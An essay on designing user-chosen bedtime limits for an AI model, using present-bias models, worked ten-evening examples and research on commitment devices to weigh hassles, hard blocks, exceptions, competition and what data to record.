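When a user asks at midnight for another hour, the assistant can't tell from the request whether the hour is worth having. A designer can still work out how each kind of limit would perform over many evenings, including some when staying up is worthwhile. The right strictness depends on how common those evenings are and how strong the user's present bias is, and a limit that is too strict or too weak can do more harm than no limit.

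### Ten evenings

Suppose the midnight user faces ten evenings. The late hour is worth 6 on seven of them and 14 on the other three, because something is due in the morning. It always makes the next day worse by 10. The user's β is 0.5, so at midnight they count that loss as 5.

With no limit, the user continues every night, since 6 and 14 are both more than 5. Each ordinary night leaves them 4 worse off (6 − 10) and each good one 4 better off (14 − 10), so the total is 7 × (−4) + 3 × 4 = −16. A hard block stops them every night, so the total is 0.

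Now add a hassle that costs 2. As before, it sends the user to bed on ordinary evenings and leaves them 2 better off on each good one, so the total is 3 × 2 = +6. (Perfect judgment about which evenings to allow, with no hassle, would have made +12.)

For a user with a β of 0.3, the same hassle fails. They count the next day's loss of 10 as only 3, so they still take an ordinary hour, which is worth 4 after the hassle. Each ordinary evening comes to 6 − 10 − 2 = −6, and the total is 7 × (−6) + 3 × 2 = −36. That is 20 worse than no limit at all, because the hassle takes 2 from each of the ten evenings without changing what they do.

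| Measure | Total with β = 0.5 | Total with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16 | −16 |
| Hassle of 0.5 | −21 | −21 |
| Hassle of 2 | +6 | −36 |
| Hassle of 3.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Hard block | 0 | 0 |

A hassle that is slightly too strong does much less harm than one that is slightly too weak. Raising a hassle that already works from 2 to 3 leaves the user 3 worse off over the ten evenings, because they face the extra unit only on the good ones. If a hassle of 2 just fails to work, they lose 42. A user whose β is 0.3 but who believes it is 0.5 would choose the hassle of 2 and expect +6, much as some of John's savers chose penalties too small to make them save.

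A hassle of 4 uses up everything this user gains on good evenings, but stopping them on ordinary ones takes a hassle greater than 6 − 10β. When β is below 0.2, that is more than 4, so no hassle does better than a block. Whether the hassle helps also depends on how many evenings are good. If seven of the ten were good, the user would make +16 with no limit and +14 with the hassle of 2.

An allowance of three late-night passes can fail for a user who knows their own weakness. Suppose each evening has a 30% chance of being good, and staying up late is worth 4 on a good evening and −4 on a bad one. On the last evening, a user with a pass left will use it whether or not the evening is good, for an average result of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.6. They foresee this the evening before, so they have no reason to save the pass and use it that evening instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier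 evening, so they use all three passes on the first three nights, for an average total of −4.8. A naive user, who expects to save the passes for good evenings, keeps some of them longer and does better.

### When a simple ceiling is the best rule

The user in these examples either takes the hour or doesn't. Often the choice is how long to stay, and for that kind of choice economists have worked out when a plain ceiling is the best possible rule. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who will divide a sum of money between spending now (c) and spending later (k). Just before choosing, the person learns how badly they need money now, a number θ (theta) that nobody else can observe. They then maximize

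θU(c) + βW(k)

where U and W are the satisfaction they get from spending now and later. Looking ahead, they would have wanted the same thing without the β. They can rule out some divisions of the money beforehand, but they can't make the rule depend on θ, because only they will know it.

Under certain conditions, a saver's best option is to set a minimum amount to save and stay free to decide whether to save more. They could do this by putting the minimum in a locked account and the rest in an ordinary one. For a late-night user, the equivalent is a maximum number of minutes.

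Suppose that a user is equally likely to need anything from 0 to 60 minutes after eleven, that at midnight they always want twice what they need, and that the harm from a wrong length grows with the square of the error. The user never needs more than 60 minutes, so nothing justifies a ceiling above 60. The best ceiling is 40 minutes. It cuts the user short whenever they need more than 20 minutes, and it equals their average need on those evenings. The optimum in Amador and colleagues' savings model has the same property. If the user wanted three times what they needed, the best ceiling would be 36 minutes. Stronger temptation also calls for a stricter rule in the savings model.

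The result depends on several conditions:

- Nobody else can verify the need. If somebody could, the person would simply write the exceptions into the rule.
- Temptation always pulls the same way, towards more now.
- The rule can only remove options. It can't move money from people with small needs to people with large ones.
- Needs have an upper limit. With some distributions that have none, complete freedom is best.
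- Larger needs don't become rare too quickly. With a β of 0.5, their frequency may fall by at most about 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in the need. With a β of 0.8 the figure is 6 percent, so mild temptation makes the condition easier to meet.
- One period's need doesn't help predict the next. Halac and Yared study the case where it does, as when a deadline keeps someone busy all week.

The ten evenings don't meet the fifth condition, because the hour is worth either 6 or 14 and nothing in between. In such cases the best rule can include pure wasted effort, like the hassle of 2. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correcting a claim by Amador and colleagues that two levels of need never require such waste. They also showed that the waste can fall on the people with the greatest need, as it does on the user's good evenings. In an earlier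 working paper, they use the same reasoning to explain why banks charge for early withdrawals from fixed-term deposits. Many customers withdraw early despite the charge when they run short of cash.

Amador and colleagues also consider people who can resist temptation but find it tiring. A restriction has a second benefit for them because it spares them that effort. The ten-evening totals don't include this benefit. If going to bed while the assistant was still available took 1 unit of willpower on each ordinary evening, the hassle's total would fall from +6 to −1, and the block would be the better choice.

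### Measures that reach everybody

A provider that switches a limit on for everyone also affects people who never needed one. For such cases, *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposes "asymmetric paternalism", the principle of preferring measures that greatly help people who make mistakes and place little burden on others.

The ten evenings give a rough estimate of how common present bias must be to justify each limit. Without any limit, a user with no present bias stays up only on the three good evenings and ends with +12. The hassle of 2 lowers this by 6, to +6, while the user with a β of 0.5 gains 22. If these are the only two kinds of user, the hassle does more good than harm once about 21 percent of them are present-biased. With a hard block, the unbiased user loses 12 and the other gains 16, so the threshold rises to 43 percent.

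If people can opt out through a one-time effort of 1, the unbiased user loses 1 instead of 6. But naive users also expect to stay up only on good evenings, so the hassle looks like a pure nuisance to them, and they have the same reason to opt out as people who don't need the limit. They keep the limit only if they don't get round to opting out.

The test also assumes that the hassle is strong enough. For a user with a β of 0.3, the hassle is too weak, so they lose 20 and gain nothing. A measure that seems gentle because it restricts nobody can still do the most harm to the people it is meant to help.

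### What the designer doesn't know

These calculations use values for β and for each evening that no real designer has. Rizzo and Whitman (2009) base their objection to paternalistic policies on this problem in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*. They accept, for the sake of argument, the evidence that people make systematic mistakes, but deny that policymakers can learn enough to correct them. Policymakers, they argue, would need to know people's true preferences, the size of each bias, what people already do to control themselves, how their biases interact, whether outside help will weaken their self-control, and how much all of this differs from person to person.

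For the midnight user, differences between people are enough to turn +6 into −36. Interacting biases can also make a correction backfire. Suppose a user with a β of 0.5 overestimates the harm of a late night as 13. They count it as 6.5, which is more than the 6 they gain by staying up, so they go to bed. If the assistant then shows them data that the true figure is 10, they count it as 5 and stay up. A user who has always left the laptop in the kitchen may also stop doing so once the assistant promises to keep them off it.

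Rizzo and Whitman look for evidence of weakness in a person's other choices, since they don't think a single late night shows it. For example, a worker who drinks away his wages may start taking a route home that avoids the bar. They give little weight to statements like "I want to save more", which are easy to make. They argue that an outsider can find out whether a better method exists only by offering people more methods and seeing which ones they choose.

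The objection is to government policy, and a limit that the user chooses avoids part of it because the user supplies the goal. But the limit may still be too strict or too weak, since users may not know their own β. People also sign up for commitments that don't help them, as they did with the gym contracts, so choice alone can't settle which method works. Unlike a legislature, an assistant can start with a guess, see what the user does over two weeks, and ask them during the day what they think of the limit.

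### The question at noon

An assistant built on these results asks each adult user once, in the daytime, whether they want a limit. It doesn't preselect an answer, because a required choice works better than a default when people's needs differ widely. A nurse who works nights, for example, can say no and won't be asked again.

A user who says yes then chooses when the limit begins, which days it applies and what may continue past it. They also say how many late nights they would like next week, how many they expect, and whether the limit should hold even if they later ask the assistant to ignore it.

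People normally expect their latest instruction to count. Someone who asks for short answers at noon and a long one at midnight has changed their mind, and an assistant that held them to the first request would be a nuisance. The assistant should put an earlier instruction ahead of a later one only when the user has asked it to.

The wording of these questions will influence the answers. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them, so asking is an intervention. They distinguish between immediate wants, goals, a person's sense of who they are, and broader values, and warn against treating any one of these as the fixed target for an AI system. They support their theory with some research from psychology but do not report a trial of an assistant. A provider could check how much wording matters by asking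 half its users "When do you want to stop?" and the other half "When do you want to be asleep?" If the two groups chose very different limits, the provider should be less confident that either answer reflects a settled plan.

The assistant then shows the rule in plain words for the user to confirm, for example "After 11 p.m. from Sunday to Thursday, wait five minutes and give a reason. Job applications are exempt." A separate program stores and enforces the rule, so nothing said in a conversation can change it. The payment protocol that keeps spending limits outside a shopping agent's control uses the same separation.

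### What happens at eleven

The limit applies to sessions in progress as well as new ones. The user gets a warning at 10:45 so they can finish a paragraph. At 11:00 the screen shows the rule they set, with a large button for stopping and a smaller one for continuing. In the one sec experiment, the option to turn back mattered more than the wait or the message.

If the user chooses to continue, they type a reason and wait five minutes. Nobody knows whether this amounts to 2 units for any particular person, or whether five minutes is the right length. During the wait, the screen shows the decision and a question about when they have to get up, because in the experiments, waiting helped people who already knew what they were deciding.

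The assistant can also make stopping more attractive by offering to finish the user's question overnight. Suppose an ordinary hour is worth 6 units, and 3 of them come from an answer that would be just as useful at breakfast. If the assistant promises the answer by then, a user with a β of 0.5 values stopping at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at midnight and staying at 6 − 5 = +1, so the user goes to bed without any hassle. With a β of 0.3, the user still prefers staying (+3 against 0.9), but a hassle of just over 2 is now enough to change that, where before it took more than 3. The offer doesn't change the choice on the night before a deadline, when the user should stay up anyway. It will do less for someone who stays up because they enjoy the conversation.

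Continuing opens the assistant for 30 minutes, and one tap then adds another 30. Even a barrier that is easy to break may help here. Fennell's *Personalizing Precommitment* describes a study by Soman and Cheema in which labourers in rural India received part of their weekly wages in sealed envelopes. When the savings target was 12 percent of wages, families saved more if the money was split between two envelopes than if it was all in one. They often opened the first envelope but tended to leave the second alone. The second half hour shouldn't require another full wait, because two hassles of 2 would use up the whole benefit of a good evening (14 − 10 − 4 = 0).

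After two weeks, the assistant shows the user how many late nights they had and asks which ones they regret. If they went ahead on most evenings and regret most of those late nights, the hassle is too weak, and the assistant offers a longer wait, a hard block or no limit. It shouldn't offer to leave things as they are, since doing so had the worst result in the table.

### Arguing with the limit

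Users can argue with an assistant, which savers can't do with a locked account. A user who set a bedtime limit at lunchtime may say that night, "I was being silly at lunchtime." That might be true, and an assistant that aims to be agreeable will tend to accept it. Arguing also keeps the user up, so someone who spends 25 minutes persuading the assistant to allow 20 more loses 45 minutes of sleep.

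The conversational part of the assistant therefore can't change the limit. If the user objects, it says once that they set this rule and asked the assistant to enforce it, points to the button for continuing, and offers to bring up the objection at noon. It doesn't assess the objection, because it can't verify it. The user can still continue by waiting and giving a reason, so someone with a real need loses little when the assistant refuses to debate.

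The assistant also shouldn't try to persuade the user to stop. A language model could produce endless arguments for going to bed and tailor them to what it knows about the user's job, health or children. Kanwal and Tran want limits on how AI systems influence what people come to want, and a provider could set one here by letting the assistant repeat reasons the user gave at noon but not add new ones. If the user wrote "I'm useless at work after a late night," the screen can show that sentence at eleven. The user can dismiss it, but the values behind the restriction are their own.

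Some users object to a limit because their circumstances have changed. A user may, for example, have changed jobs and now start work at two in the afternoon. They still wait five minutes tonight, and at noon the next day the assistant asks whether to remove the limit. One short, unnecessary wait is worth accepting so that the assistant doesn't have to decide at midnight which objections are sincere.

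### Exceptions and who judges them

The limit doesn't apply to emergencies. If somebody writes at two in the morning about chest pain, thoughts of suicide or a person trying to get into the house, the assistant responds at once without asking for a reason. Some users will invent an emergency to get past the screen, which leaves them 4 worse off on an ordinary evening, but someone could die if the assistant turned away a real emergency. The paperwork the savings banks required may have put off clients with genuine emergencies, so an assistant shouldn't ask for proof.

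The user can decide foreseeable cases for themselves, because until six in the evening they can exempt a task for that night without penalty. If they know about one of their three good evenings beforehand, the ten-evening total rises from +6 to +8.

The assistant has to judge only whether a request after eleven belongs to a task on the exempt list. Waiving the hassle saves the user 2 on a good evening, but on an ordinary evening they stay up and lose 4. The assistant should therefore waive it only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the evening is a good one. If it wrongly keeps the hassle, the user loses 2 but can still wait and then finish the application.

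A hard block has no such way through, so mistakes matter more. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction"* lists social accountability and oversight among the ways to help people resist temptation, and a user who chooses a block could name a friend who may lift it. The friend might be asleep, and the user would have to explain what they were doing, which will deter some people from asking even when they have a good reason to continue. This arrangement suits people for whom the waits haven't worked.

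### Loosening and ending the limit

The user can tighten the limit at any time, and the change applies at once. A request to loosen it stays pending until noon the next day, when the assistant asks whether they still want the change. If they don't answer, the limit stays as it is. The assistant asks at noon because a fixed 24-hour wait, like those used for gambling limits, can end at another tempting hour. For a user who works nights, the assistant would ask in the middle of their waking day.

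How a limit ends depends on how strict it is. A hassle continues until the user ends it at noon, because an outdated one means at most a short wait on the evenings when they need the assistant. A hard block expires after two weeks unless the user renews it, because they lose 4 on every good evening it is in place. Even during a block, the user can always cancel their subscription, download their data or delete their account. A provider that blocked these too would be using the user's commitment to keep a customer.

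### The rival one tab away

Competition from other companies' assistants limits how strict any of these mechanisms can be. Suppose opening an equally good rival takes an effort of 0.5. The user will do that rather than put up with a hassle of 2. On an ordinary evening, the hour is worth 6 − 0.5 − 5 = +0.5 to them at the rival, so they go there. Over ten evenings, they end up at −21 with either a hassle or a hard block, compared with −16 if their own assistant had left them alone. Making the limit stricter wouldn't change the result.

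The overnight answer also helps here, because going to bed with an answer on the way is worth 1.5 at midnight, more than the 0.5 the rival offers. A rival that doesn't have the user's files or earlier conversations is also less useful. If an hour with the rival is worth 5 instead of 6, its net value falls to −0.5 (5 − 0.5 − 5) and the user loses interest.

For other users, the limit has to cover more than one product. At noon the assistant can ask what they would open if it weren't available and show them how to limit those apps on their phone or computer, where one rule can cover several companies' apps. A provider has little commercial reason to block only its own product, and may make the hassle weak enough that nobody leaves. But a hassle of 0.5 leaves both users in the table worse off than no limit does.

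### What to record

A count of late sessions over the ten evenings would be misleading. The user with a β of 0.5 would have ten late sessions with no limit, three with the hassle and none with the block, so the block would look best even though the hassle leaves them better off. The user with a β of 0.3 would have ten with or without the hassle, so the hassle would look harmless when it had made them worse off by 20.

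The assistant therefore records when the limit appeared, what the user did, and how long they stayed. At noon the next day, after randomly selected evenings, it asks whether the extra time was worth it or, if they stopped, whether they lost anything important by stopping. It also asks when they went to sleep and whether they used another assistant. If it asked after every late night, people would learn to dismiss the questions as they do other prompts.

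As in the savings trials, the provider could test the limit by offering it to a random half of the users who want fewer late nights. It could then randomly assign those who accept a wait of one, five or fifteen minutes, for two weeks each. The results would show roughly how much friction different users need, which designers can't know beforehand. The provider should keep surveying users for a few weeks after a limit ends, because the weakened self-control that Rizzo and Whitman worry about would show up only then.

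None of this requires the text of the conversations. The provider can delete the times and answers after three months. Until then, it can withhold them from anyone who sells subscriptions or advertising, because a list of the nights when someone found it hardest to stop would be valuable to a marketer.
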